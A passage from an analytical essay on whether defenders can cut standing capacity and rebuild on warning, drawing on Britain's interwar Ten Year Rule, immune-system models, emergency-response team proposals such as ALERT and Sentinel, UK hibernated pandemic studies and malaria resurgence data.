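Money saved in quiet years keeps its value. A government that saves £10 million a year for ten years, and uses it to pay off debt at 5 per cent interest, ends up about £126 million better off, which is more than Britain spent on defence in 1934-35. British officials came to call economic strength a "fourth arm of defence", alongside the army, navy and air force. They doubted that Britain could match Germany in a short war, but thought it could win a long one if its finances and industry held out.

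A large military threat also takes time to grow, and its growth is hard to hide. Germany was building an air force in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles, but at the end of 1934 its squadrons had only 146 aircraft, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*. It owned 565 aircraft of types suitable for front-line units, but many lacked engines or other essential parts. Early that year the British General Staff had estimated that Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939, which turned out to be about right. Threats that need no factories give less notice. Malaria, for example, has often returned after governments cut the programmes against it.

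Releasing capacity can leave forces unready when war begins. Betts writes that American forces were unready for most of the country's wars and suffered damaging defeats in the early battles. The standard example is Task Force Smith, an army unit that went from Japan to Korea at the start of the Korean War and was soon fleeing the North Koreans. The Cato Institute, which favours keeping some units at lower readiness, replies that readiness was only one cause of that defeat and perhaps not the main one. The unit deployed quickly but lacked the ability to fight when it arrived.

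### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told the armed forces to base their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force for one. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1924 vol 169 cc1304-5* (1924), the official record of Parliament, the instruction also called for provision to expand trained units in an emergency. On paper, therefore, Britain had a policy of releasing capacity and rebuilding it on warning.

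The policy changed in 1928 at the urging of Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the budget as chancellor of the exchequer. On 5 July the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on military planning, recommended that the forces should assume "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", according to the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928). The Cabinet adopted the new rule, which meant that the ten years started again every day. The committee was to review the assumption once a year, by June at the latest, and any department that thought circumstances had changed had a duty to ask for an earlier review.

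The 1928 wording removed the deadline for rebuilding. The safe period set in 1919 would have ended in August 1929, so work on a defence that took eight years to rebuild would have had to start in 1921. The new version assumed that war was always ten years away, so rebuilding did not have to start until somebody cancelled the rule.

By the early 1930s the heads of the army, navy and air force were reporting serious weaknesses. In 1914 the army could mobilise six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in less than three weeks, but now it could manage only one infantry division and a cavalry brigade. A modern cruiser with six-inch guns could outrange the coastal guns of every port in the empire. In the spring of 1931 the head of the army, Sir George Milne, warned the committee that Italy and the countries defeated in 1918 were gradually forming a bloc that wanted to revise the peace settlement.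 The committee nevertheless reaffirmed the rule in June.

Japan invaded Manchuria three months later and attacked Shanghai early in 1932. Britain found that it could not protect its interests there without risking a war it was too weak to fight. Within a month the service chiefs spoke of "the writing on the wall" and asked the government to cancel the rule and start strengthening defences without waiting for the disarmament conference in Geneva. The government cancelled the rule in March 1932 and approved some work on the naval base at Singapore, but was reluctant to do much else. The Cabinet noted that the decision did not justify higher spending without regard to the country's finances.

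In the same month, the navy presented its smallest budget since 1913, about £50.5 million (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 March 1932 vol 262 cc1493-573*, 1932). The combined budget for all three services rose by about £4 million the next year. The Spectator's *Defence Estimates* (1933) attributed most of the increase to the reversal of exceptional cuts in 1932, and air spending fell slightly.

Hitler came to power in January 1933. That November the Cabinet appointed a committee of officials and service chiefs to advise on repairing the "worst deficiencies". The committee reported in February 1934 and asked for about £71 million over five years, half of it for the army. Ministers cut the total by about a third and the army's share by about half. They relied instead on a larger air force to deter Germany. In July 1934 they approved Scheme A, which was to give Britain 836 bombers and fighters at home by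 early 1939, compared with the 598 planned for in the unfinished scheme of 1923.

Spending then rose quickly, in the largest peacetime increase in British history up to that point. According to Engelsberg Ideas, it went from just over £100 million in 1932-33 to £113.9 million in 1934-35, £262 million in 1937-38 and £382.5 million in 1938-39. Defence took 2.8 per cent of national income in 1934-35 and 7.7 per cent four years later.

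### Noticing, deciding and building

A defender who waits for a warning has to notice the threat, decide to act and then build, and each step can cause a delay. The detection lag is the time between the start of harmful activity and the defender noticing it. In the timing rule, the rebuild time includes only building, while delays in noticing and deciding reduce the warning time.

Britain noticed its threats fairly quickly. It cancelled the rule six months after the invasion of Manchuria. It took somewhat longer to recognise the threat from Germany, partly because officials had been watching France. As late as 1931 the General Staff thought that France's excessive armaments kept Europe tense. Germany reappeared in official discussions as a potential enemy by the middle of 1933, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, from the official history of war production. By February 1934 the deficiencies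 committee had named it the "ultimate potential enemy".

Deciding took much longer. Scheme A was meant mainly to impress Germany and reassure the British public. It bought front-line aircraft but few of the reserves that an air force needs once it starts losing aircraft. The Cabinet approved Scheme F, the first programme designed for fighting a war, in February 1936, 47 months after the Ten Year Rule ended and 43 months before war broke out. Britain therefore spent more than half of its warning time reaching the decision.

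Ministers had reasons to hesitate: the country was in a deep economic crisis, many voters opposed rearmament, and a disarmament treaty might have made it unnecessary. In February 1934 the air secretary told the Cabinet that he was gravely worried about Britain's air position, but that larger measures would be unwise while the fate of the treaty was undecided. The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935 (AIR 20/32)* (1935) shows that he also warned that training people, buying land for airfields and putting up buildings would all take years, but that was a good reason to start the work early.

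Building aircraft was slow too. Scheme F called for more than 8,000 new aircraft in three years. After two years the air force had received 4,500, and about 3,000 of those came from earlier orders for less advanced types. Until March 1938 the government also insisted that rearmament not interfere with normal trade. By then aircraft orders had reached the limit of what the factories could make, so money was no longer the main obstacle.

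An earlier decision would have helped some parts of the programme more than others. The Spitfire and other modern aircraft were still in development in 1934 and 1935, and the air force did not want to fill its squadrons with types that would soon be obsolete. But airfields, factories and trained crews would have been useful whichever aircraft arrived. Progress was very fast once these were in place. In September 1938 only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern fighters, but a year later 26 of 39 had them.

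### How much damage the rule did

Critics blame the rule for much of Britain's weakness. The Lexington Institute's *The Ten Year Rule And Nuclear Negotiations With Iran* argues that the rule created a dangerous mindset, which made leaders resist even prudent measures after they had abandoned the rule. The service chiefs made a similar complaint in 1933, when they told the government that cancelling the rule had not removed the deficiencies it had caused.

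Revisionist historians give the Ten-Year Rule a smaller role. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, argues that its impact was modest, even in the 1920s. Research from the 1980s had already found that the rule had little effect on the services before 1924 and that the Treasury only later used it to control their spending. While Churchill ran the Treasury, from 1924 to 1929, defence spending fell from about 3 to 2.7 per cent of national income, a noticeable but not drastic cut. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, attributes the unfinished programmes of 1933 partly to the rule, partly to the foreign-policy assumptions that had made it acceptable, and partly to a lack of money. A 1930 treaty also contributed to the navy's shortage of cruisers by limiting it to fifty.

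Spending after 1932 supports the revisionists' view. If the Ten Year Rule had been the main thing holding spending down, spending should have risen once the rule was dropped that year, but it barely rose for two years. A lingering mindset could explain this, as the critics say, but so could the Depression and the disarmament talks, which were the reasons ministers gave.

Later choices also shaped the forces that Britain had in 1939. In December 1937 the Cabinet accepted a review by Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, that ranked fighting alongside European allies last among Britain's military priorities. The army would therefore lack the reserves of equipment and ammunition for a war on the Continent. The government reversed this policy in February 1939, about six months before the war. Peden, in *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, concludes that the lack of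 an effective army weakened British diplomacy in 1938 and 1939 and discouraged potential allies. A gap in defences can evidently harm a defender before any attack comes, and the timing rule leaves out this harm. But Peden also points out that Britain could have equipped the army faster in the time available only by building less for the air force.

Whether saving money strengthened Britain depends on the period. Peden thinks the Treasury's estimates of what the country could afford were not clearly wrong. Rearmament diverted industry from exports and increased imports, and by the summer of 1939 the strain was so great that the government considered taking almost wartime powers over private investment. *Early Replacement* is more critical of the earlier years. It finds that officials feared economic disruption without measuring how much labour and material rearmament would need, or considering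 how much was idle. Both can be right, because in a slump unemployed workers can make weapons without reducing other production. The economic argument for saving money was therefore weakest in the early 1930s, when Britain most needed to start rearming.

Gibbs's account also supports releasing capacity. From 1933 to 1935 the government tried to complete the programmes of the 1920s, which international changes had made out of date before the work began. It abandoned this approach only in July 1935. Fully funding those programmes in the 1920s would have given Britain a much better start, but Britain would still have needed a different force.

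### Later ten-year rules

In July 2001 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* argued for an American version of the rule and asked whether the enemies American forces were ready to fight resembled those they were likely to meet. A decade after the Cold War ended, military planners still found the idea unacceptable and treated readiness as beyond question.

The attacks of September 11 came two months later, and by October the United States was at war in Afghanistan. An assumption like Britain's in 1919, that there would be no great war and no large force sent overseas for ten years, would have looked reckless almost at once. The article's question is still relevant, though. Daniel Sukman, an army strategist, recalls in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* that American troops went into Iraq in 2003 unprepared for the insurgency that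 followed, and that the army had to revise its doctrine and training in a hurry. Keeping forces highly ready for one kind of war had also depended on a forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

Dorman argues in *The New 'Ten Year Rule' and the Defence 'Commentariat'* that Britain adopted something like the rule again in 2010. A defence review that year planned the armed forces for conflicts after 2020 and assumed that Britain would enter no new ones before then. Dorman considers this fairly reasonable at the time, because the country faced no obvious military threat and had weak public finances. By 2015 Russia had seized Crimea and Islamic State had emerged in Syria. The next review stressed how immediate these dangers were but moved the target date for the new force to 2025, so that, as in 1928, the deadline for being ready moved later as time passed.

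### What rebuilding on warning requires

The warning period must be long enough both to decide on a response and to rebuild. A defender who expects seven years' warning and needs four to agree on a response can release only the capacity it can rebuild in three. Sukman criticises military planners for assuming that political leaders will set a clear date for mobilisation, when nobody knows how long they will take to decide.

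A trigger fixed in advance can shorten this delay. During the quiet years, the defender decides which observable event will start the rebuilding, what will happen then, and where the money will come from. The 1928 rule included a yearly review and a duty to speak up, but neither obliged the government to act. Reviewers could look at worrying evidence and still reaffirm the rule, as they did in June 1931.

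The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force, which gave Britain an obvious trigger for rebuilding its own. The government could have resolved in the 1920s to release funds for airfields, training and factories once it had confirmed evidence of German military aircraft. By February 1934 it knew of 234 such aircraft and another 65 under construction. Without a trigger, it took another five months to approve Scheme A and two years to approve Scheme F.

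The trigger can also have stages. Slow but relatively cheap steps, such as buying land and training instructors, can begin on weak evidence, while large equipment orders wait for stronger evidence. This reduces the cost of false alarms, which any useful trigger will sometimes cause. It also gives people a reason to look for warning signs they might otherwise miss because the signs have become rare.

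Suppose that keeping a reserve costs $60 million a year, while releasing it and rebuilding on warning costs $400 million each time. If the threat returns once in twenty years, rebuilding costs an average of $20 million a year. Suppose also that the trigger causes a false alarm once every ten years, and that each one costs $200 million before the defender stops the work, which adds another $20 million a year. Releasing the reserve still saves $20 million a year, provided the rebuilding finishes in time. At the earlier example's harm of $20 million a day, each day of delay adds an average of $1 million a year, so finishing 20 days late would cancel the saving. A more sensitive trigger that doubled the false alarms would be worthwhile if it started the rebuilding more than 20 days sooner, as long as those days would otherwise be days of harm.

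A trigger is of little use if nobody still knows how to build the defence. Galvin warns that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to shorten the time needed to reach full readiness once a crisis has begun. BioNTech's quick start at Marburg depended on a working plant and its staff. Britain's aircraft factories had reached their limit by early 1938 even after two years of public investment in new capacity. The instruction of 1919 had called for trained units that could expand in an emergency, but by the early 1930s the army had only one infantry division it could mobilise within three weeks.

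## The case for a small core that can expand

A defender can take a middle course between a full reserve and none by keeping a core with enough people, knowledge and equipment to notice the threat's return and expand quickly. Everything else goes to present needs. The trained units in Britain's instruction of 1919 were meant to be such a core. The defender must then decide how large the core should be and what it should be able to do.

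Biologists have studied a similar choice in immune systems. For most germs, the human body keeps only a few cells that can recognise them, and these cells multiply after an infection. But it keeps a full defence ready all the time against some common features of bacteria.

### When a minimal defence is enough

Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, asked which kind of defence lets a population grow fastest in the long run. In their model the answer depends on two properties of the pathogen, the germ that causes the disease. Its frequency is the share of generations in which it is present. Its characteristic time measures how long it tends to stay present or absent. If an absent pathogen appears with probability α in the next generation, and a present one disappears with probability β, then

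*frequency = α / (α + β)*

*characteristic time = −1 / ln(1 − α − β)*

A pathogen with α = 0.05 and β = 0.45 and one with α = 0.01 and β = 0.09 are both present in 10 per cent of generations. The first stays for about two generations at a time, while the second stays for about 11 and then stays away for 100. Their characteristic times are 1.4 and 9.5 generations, respectively.

The model has three main costs. An unprotected organism incurs an infection cost only when the pathogen is present. A protected organism incurs a smaller activation cost when the pathogen is present, but also a standing cost when it is absent. Defences with a higher standing cost have a lower activation cost. In the main example of Mayer and colleagues, the infection cost is 3. A defence with no standing cost has an activation cost of 1.8, while the strongest defence has a cost of 1 whether or not the pathogen is present.

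The model subtracts these costs from the logarithm of the number of offspring. A cost of 1 leaves an organism with 37 per cent of the offspring it would otherwise have had, and a cost of 3 leaves it with 5 per cent. Logarithms are appropriate because populations grow by multiplication, so one that shrinks to 5 per cent of its size has to grow twentyfold to recover. The model therefore gives near-ruin more weight than an ordinary average would.

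If every member of the population carries the same defence, its average cost is easy to calculate from these values:

| Share of generations with the pathogen | No protection | Defence with no standing cost | Defence with a standing cost of 0.26 | Full standing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 1.00 |

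A defence with no standing cost is best when the pathogen is rare, full defence is best when it is frequent, and a defence with a partial standing cost is best in between. With these costs, the best defence changes at frequencies of about 38 and 71 per cent. When Mayer and colleagues tried other costs, these thresholds moved but the order stayed the same.

This pattern applies to pathogens that come and go quickly, and vertebrates have all three kinds of defence. Their adaptive immune system relies on a few cells for each pathogen, which multiply when that pathogen appears. Their innate immune system has receptors that always recognise molecules common to many bacteria. Natural killer cells are intermediate, because their numbers vary with the infections an animal has had.

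When a pathogen persists for many generations, full-strength protection works best, but only some of the population needs to carry it, because their descendants have time to take over. Some bacteria therefore randomly switch on and off the surface molecules that viruses attach to. Against persistent but rare viruses, the best method in the model is to acquire protection after meeting the virus and pass it on to offspring, because it stays useful for generations. Bacteria do this with CRISPR, which stores pieces of viral DNA.

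A receded threat is rare by definition, so if its returns are brief, the cheapest defence does best in the model. But the model assumes this defence costs nothing in quiet times. That is nearly true of a few extra cells, but a core of trained staff needs salaries. At a threat frequency of 10 per cent, a standing cost of more than about 0.13 would make the cheapest defence worse than no protection.

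### Why the best strategy can change abruptly

As the pathogen in the example becomes more frequent, the best standing cost can either rise gradually from 0 to 1 or jump. *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2017) shows that which of these happens depends on how much protection a partial defence provides.

Suppose the only intermediate defence costs 0.6 in quiet times and 1.5 during an attack. However frequent attacks are, either the defence with no standing cost or the strongest defence is then better than this compromise. The best choice switches abruptly from the first to the second when the frequency of attack passes 56 per cent. This jump also requires that the population cannot mix the two defences. Otherwise, some members could carry one and some the other, and their shares could shift gradually.

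Many human defences work poorly when only partly built. Without radar, Britain's fighters would have been of little use against fast bombers, however many the air force had bought. Halving the budget for such a defence can remove most of the protection, so a defender should compare complete packages instead of cutting every part equally.

A jump also means that a small change in the estimated frequency can reverse the right decision. Choosing wrongly near the threshold matters little, though, because the two options cost almost the same there. At a frequency of 54 per cent, the cheapest defence costs 0.97 and the strongest 1.00. A defender close to the threshold can reasonably keep the present arrangement, since switching also has a cost.

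### What institutions cannot copy

Natural selection has had a very long time to fit immune systems to the pathogens around them, whereas a health ministry may see one severe pandemic in a generation. Selection also favours the growth of the whole population, whatever happens to individual members. A bacterial population can leave many members unprotected because the survivors' descendants replace those that die, but no government could treat its citizens this way.

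The model also leaves out coevolution, in which pathogens adapt to the defences they meet. Its boundaries are clear for large populations, but when Mayer and colleagues simulated fewer than about a thousand individuals, the boundaries blurred and the best strategies hedged more, because a small population can die out after one bad run. A country usually has only one health ministry, so it is closer to the small-population case and has a reason to keep more protection than is optimal in the model.

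The most important difference is probably the speed of growth. Activated immune cells double about every half a day to two days (Schnaack and Nourmohammad, 2020, *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory*). At that rate, a few cells can multiply a thousandfold in 5 to 20 days, whereas training a new epidemiologist takes years.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A full response needs 320 people, each of whom costs $200,000 a year. As in the earlier example, the warning comes 30 days ahead, and each day of harm after that adds an average of $1 million to the yearly loss. Harm continues until the whole team is in place. The smallest core that can reach full size in time is then:

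| Time the team needs to double | Core | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40 people | $8 million |
| 30 days | 160 people | $32 million |
| 60 days | about 226 people | $45 million |
| Cannot grow | 320 people | $64 million |

A smaller core would cost more than it saved in each case. With a doubling time of 10 days, cutting the core from 40 people to 20 would save $4 million a year in salaries but add 10 days of harm each time the threat returned, which would cost $10 million a year. With a doubling time of 60 days, the best core is large, at 70 per cent of the full team.

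A defender who wants a small core should therefore invest in ways to expand it faster. Former staff who have agreed to return, written procedures and spare equipment would all help. It would also help to choose core staff who can train and manage others, because even excellent specialists may take months to absorb their first recruits if none of them has supervised anyone before.

### Specialised or general capacity

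After an infection, the body keeps memory cells in case the same germ returns. If it does, these cells start dividing one or two days earlier than inexperienced cells, and two to three times as many of them join the response. But the germ may have changed. The structure of a memory cell's receptor usually lets it bind either one version of a germ tightly or several versions more loosely, but not both.

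Schnaack and Nourmohammad calculated which kind of immune memory is most useful over an organism's life. The result depends on how far a germ changes between infections, relative to the range of the most specialised receptor. If the change is less than about 20 per cent of that range, specialised memory works best. Between 20 and 60 per cent, broader but weaker memory is better. Beyond 60 per cent, old memory is of little use and the body has to produce a new response each time.

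The body cannot predict how fast a new germ will change. In the model, the best way to handle a wide mixture of germs is to store two separate kinds of memory, one highly specialised and the other about half as specialised, and neither can replace the other. Real immune systems seem to do something similar, since they store both broad, weakly binding memory cells and specialised ones.

A less obvious drawback of general capacity is that it may respond too weakly to stop a threat and delay a better response. Immunologists call the immune system's version of this "original antigenic sin". During the 2009 flu pandemic, some people who had caught related strains in childhood produced antibodies that concentrated on a few features shared by the old and new viruses. When those features changed in 2013–14, the virus hit middle-aged people disproportionately hard. Britain made a comparable mistake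 when it spent the first years of rearmament trying to complete the programmes of the 1920s. A core should therefore have a rule for abandoning its old plan if it isn't working.

Breadth can also come from many narrow defences. In the model by Chardès, Vergassola and colleagues (2021), in *Affinity maturation for an optimal balance*, the immune system can scatter specialised memory cells around the last version of a virus, to cover what it might become. If the virus typically moves a distance *s* between infections, each type of memory covers a distance *r*, and the virus can vary in *d* independent ways, the system needs roughly

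*(s/r)^d*

types of memory. They are worth their cost as long as this number, multiplied by the cost of one type, is less than the cost of an infection without any memory. When *s* is three times *r*, a virus that varies in two ways requires about 9 types, and one that varies in four ways requires about 81. Specialised preparation therefore soon becomes unaffordable against a threat that can change in many ways. Chardès and colleagues also find that storing no memory is best if the body's general defences are already good enough.

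Whether one generalist or several specialists work better depends on how predictable conditions are. *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies* gives an example with two environments. One specialist has a growth factor of 1 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, another has 0.3 and 1, and a generalist has 0.8 and 0.7. If both environments are equally common and alternate at random, the generalist's average growth factor is 0.75 per generation, compared with 0.62 for an equal mixture of the specialists. If the first environment occurs 95 per cent of the time, its specialist averages 0.92 and the generalist 0.79. Specialists also do better when each environment lasts many generations, because the population has time to shift towards the right type.

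A defender who expects the same threat to return should therefore keep the specialised tools that worked last time, while one who expects it to return in a different form needs people who can work on several versions of the problem. If the defender doesn't know which to expect, the immune models support keeping some of each.

### An on-call team for emergencies

*Case for emergency response teams* (technicalities and Kulveit, 2022) proposes a very general core, a team of researchers and managers who would be ready for the next crisis. Gavin Leech, who writes as "technicalities", and Jan Kulveit called it ALERT, for Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team. Kulveit had left AI alignment research for a year to work on Covid-19.

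Kulveit and Leech argue that influence over the long-term future is concentrated in short periods, some of which will be crises. During a crisis, it is clearer what would help, powerful people are making decisions, and governments consider policies they would normally reject. The results can last for decades, as airport security checks have. A prepared team could therefore achieve more in a few weeks than in years of ordinary work.

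The argument is plausible but incomplete, because crises also attract a lot of money and talent. Cotton-Barratt's model of research, described earlier, implies that one more team adds less when many others are working on the same problem. A prepared team would therefore have an advantage mostly in the first days or weeks, before the others arrive. Kulveit and Leech do emphasise speed, as each of their 30 to 50 reservists would need to be more than 90 per cent likely to switch to emergency work at two days' notice.

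Kulveit and Leech accept that the best candidates might have to give up too much to wait full-time. They propose leaving reservists in their normal jobs, on call, and bringing them together for an exercise of 7 to 14 days a year. For 40 reservists, a 14-day exercise would take about one and a half person-years annually, compared with 40 if they all waited full-time. A permanent secretary would watch for emergencies, and a dormant organisation would have its legal status, bank account and procedures in place.

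On-call work answers most of the objection, but it restricts who can join. Kulveit and Leech suggest academics, consultants, self-employed people and doctoral students, who can change projects more easily than a hospital manager or a government scientist. Even if each reservist meets the 90 per cent target for availability, a team of five has only a 59 per cent chance of being complete, and a team of ten a 35 per cent chance, assuming absences are independent. In a crisis the absences would probably coincide, because employers would need the same people. Every important role therefore needs a deputy.

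The trigger is also unclear. The proposal describes it as a specified, relatively low threshold of risk, but also calls for a high bar for activating the team. The two could be consistent if a small probability of a very severe event were enough to activate it, but Kulveit and Leech give no numbers.

ALERT never got far enough to test this. In October 2022 Leech reported that it had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was far along in hiring a director after 30 interviews and trials. But FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed the following month, and the grant ALERT expected from it never arrived. Other funders declined. In June 2024 Leech wrote that ALERT had consisted of five people and a list of contacts until it ended. He said the main obstacle was having to find a director and funding at the same time, when each depended on the other.

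Kulveit and Leech met a similar obstacle in their Covid-19 project, where the main bottleneck was often a shortage of people who could both do research and manage it. Volunteers for the list were evidently easier to find than someone to lead them, so a defender building such a team should probably hire the leader first.

### Forecasters with a reserve team

Sentinel, a small non-profit organisation, combines a reserve emergency response team with an early-warning service. In its original design, according to its website, forecasters follow the news and estimate the chance that current events will lead to a global catastrophe. If the danger becomes high enough, they alert the reserve team and then the public. This gives the team a regular source of warnings and the forecasters somebody who can act on them. One weekly report from early 2025 gave the status as "greenish", meaning that Sentinel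 recommended no costly urgent action to the reserve team (Sentinel, 2025).

The two halves have fared differently. Rai and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, reported that the organisation employed five part-time forecasters and that its newsletter had grown from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in a year. It had put less emphasis on emergency response because money was short. They called their old way of organising the reserve team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable", and planned to replace it with an alert system that anyone could join and that would record what each volunteer could do.

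The alert system would cost $130,000 for development and its first year. Rai and Sempere also wanted $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, $100,000 they could spend within 24 hours, and $45,000 for three drills. The total of $425,000 was more than the roughly $300,000 a year Sentinel was running on, and none of it had funding at the time. The forecasters were still publishing in the summer of 2026, when Sentinel gave a 60 per cent chance of binding American rules on AI risks by the end of the year.

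A likely reason for the difference is that forecasters produce something every week that readers can use and judge, while a response team may have nothing to show for years. Early warning without a response team is still useful if other organisations act on it, but much less useful for the neglected emergencies that Sentinel wanted to cover, where nobody else might be ready to act.

### Whether such teams perform

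Sentinel's forecasts have a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, of 0.178. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Rai and Sempere acknowledge that they don't know what to compare the score with, since it depends on how hard the questions were. The score measures only forecasting, and neither ALERT nor Sentinel has shown that a reserve of generalists can limit a catastrophe.

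Rai and Sempere's main example of a successful response is VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that told Americans where to find Covid-19 vaccines while clinics were throwing away unused doses. It is good evidence that a small outside group can fix a problem officials have missed. But VaccinateCA formed during the crisis, so it also shows such groups can sometimes appear without a standing reserve. To justify its cost, a reserve would have to start sooner or do better than these groups.

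Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had a more discouraging experience. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities said in a comment on ALERT that it had moved five researchers to full-time work on Covid-19 in March 2020. They found no practical opportunities better than their normal work, and only one stayed on the subject for another six months. The organisation reassigned its staff easily but had little for them to do, a risk that is greater for generalists than for people with a prepared task.

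The best evidence comes from British medical research, where studies were prepared in advance. During the 2009 flu pandemic, British funders quickly paid for new studies, but some finished too late to have much effect on patient care. A study that already had funding in 2008 published its results within weeks of the first two British cases. In 2012 the National Institute for Health Research therefore funded nine studies that would obtain permissions, arrange data collection and then wait for a pandemic, as Simpson, Beever and colleagues (2019) explain in *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio*.

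Eight of the nine hibernated pandemic flu studies were activated for Covid-19, according to Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020) in *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio*. One had collected data on more than 3,250 hospital patients by the end of March 2020. Another, a planned trial of the cheap steroid dexamethasone against flu, became part of RECOVERY, a large trial of Covid-19 treatments. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient within two weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic. Its results in June showed that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

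This record is impressive, but the leaders of the studies wrote the account, and they judge a study's success largely by whether it started. RECOVERY also began testing drugs that none of the nine studies had prepared for, so part of its speed came from something other than their preparation. Randomised trials have tested one kind of small responsive force, teams that treat people living near new malaria cases, but no comparable trial has tested general emergency teams.

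The British studies also show that a specialised core can be useful against other threats. Most of the nine were designed for flu, and in 2018 the researchers were asked to adapt them to other new infections. Questions about which patients need a hospital bed, or how pregnant women fare, were much the same for a coronavirus. A system for tracking severe flu in pregnancy had already helped researchers study Zika.

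Keeping the studies ready took continual work. Hospital administrators unfamiliar with standby studies regularly tried to close them, and researchers had to keep explaining that they were on standby. One study relied on a patient-record system that doctors were abandoning, so its team had to add a second system. A study of how doctors decide whom to send to hospital ran at 5 to 20 practices every winter, which kept its procedures working. The dexamethasone team rehearsed launching its study and found that it needed deputies for key staff, including the chief investigator.

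The ninth study was supposed to measure how many people had caught the virus, using blood samples from the Health Survey for England, a yearly household survey. In 2019 Simpson and colleagues had noted that the study could work only if the survey continued during a pandemic. In 2020 the survey cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing, so the study could not collect its samples in time. A rehearsal that included social distancing would probably have exposed this problem early enough to find another source of blood samples.

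## How quickly a threat returns when defences are reduced

A small core of defences is enough only if the threat returns slowly enough for the core to expand. The best-documented evidence on how quickly threats return comes from malaria, because dozens of countries have let successful programmes weaken and health workers recorded what followed.

In many places the programme is also the main thing keeping malaria rare, so cutting it raises the return rate itself.

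### Why suppressed malaria comes back

Mosquitoes spread malaria from person to person. Epidemiologists measure a place's potential for malaria by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections that one infection would cause if nobody tried to stop it. R0 depends on the local mosquitoes, the environment and people's living conditions. Bed nets and spraying indoor walls with insecticide prevent infections while they last but usually leave R0 unchanged. When these measures stop, malaria tends to return to the level that R0 supports.

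Suppose each infection would cause three others without control, and control prevents 80 per cent of them. Each infection then causes only 0.6 others, so the disease declines. If the programme stops when ten infections remain, and each round of new infections takes two months, a round will produce more than 7,000 new infections after a year. Where each infection causes only 1.2 others without control, it will produce about 30. A thousandfold increase takes about a year in the first case and more than six years in the second. In reality, growth slows as more people become infected or immune.

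A country with no local cases is still at risk, because travellers can bring the parasite back. But R0 can fall over several decades as the country develops, and eventually active control may no longer be needed to keep the disease from returning.

### Seventy-five resurgences

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, found 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. They searched medical databases for reports of resurgence and counted only cases where malaria rose for more than one year or season in a place where control measures had reduced it.

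According to the reports, a weakened control programme contributed to 68 of the 75 malaria resurgences (91 per cent). A rise in the local potential for malaria contributed to 44, often because infected people or mosquitoes had moved into the area, and resistance to drugs or insecticides contributed to 24. Many resurgences had several causes. Lack of money was the most common specific cause and contributed to about half of the resurgences. In 17 cases the control measures were deliberately stopped, often because they were part of a pilot project with a fixed end.

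Five of the cases show how fast malaria can return:

| Place | What changed | Malaria before | Malaria afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garki, Nigeria | Pilot project ended | Under 5% of people infected | About 50% by 1975, roughly a year later |
| Pare-Taveta, on the Kenya–Tanzania border | Pilot project ended in 1959 | Greatly reduced | Back to the original level within three years |
| Sri Lanka | Spraying stopped in 1964 | 150 cases in 1964 | 538,000 cases in 1969 |
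| Zanzibar's main island | Government suspended spraying | Under 5% infected in 1967 | 54% infected in 1973 |
| Thailand | Foreign aid phased out in 1970 | 1.7% of blood tests positive in 1969 | 8% positive within six years |

Success sometimes led to the cuts. In Swaziland malaria became so rare in the 1950s that officials no longer saw it as a public health problem. The programme shrank from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. Elsewhere the defence was never affordable without outside help. In the highlands of western Kenya, the World Health Organization (WHO) supported three rounds of spraying that cut infection to 2 per cent or less, and the local government took over the cost in 1957. Another round would have cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so the spraying stopped, and malaria had risen strikingly by 1959.

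The evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence that malaria returned. Cohen and colleagues found 273 claims about what had caused a resurgence, and only 45 of them (16 per cent) came with an in-depth analysis. In 27 of those 45, the cause given was a weakened programme. Malaria can also return without any cut in control efforts. *Dramatic resurgence of malaria after 7 years of intensive vector control interventions* describes such a resurgence in Tororo, Uganda, which followed a change of insecticide and the rise of a different mosquito species.

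### The missing cases

The figure of 91 per cent is the share of resurgences in which a programme had weakened, not the chance that malaria returns after a cut. Estimating that chance would also require counting the programmes that weakened without a resurgence, and Cohen and colleagues collected only resurgences. Yukich and Chitnis (2017) make this criticism in *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*.

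The chance of a resurgence after a programme weakens depends on how many programmes weakened without one, and that number is missing from the review. The chance would be 50 per cent if there were 68 such programmes and 10 per cent if there were 612, and the review is compatible with both. If about nine in ten programmes weaken at some point anyway, the figure of 91 per cent would not even show that weakening makes a resurgence more likely. The argument from R0 and the speed of return at places like Garki are better evidence that it does.

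Cohen and colleagues found that only four of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria later had a resurgence. If the 50 had been free of malaria for 40 years on average, that would be one resurgence per 500 malaria-free years. Taiwan stayed free of malaria even though its potential for the disease had been high.

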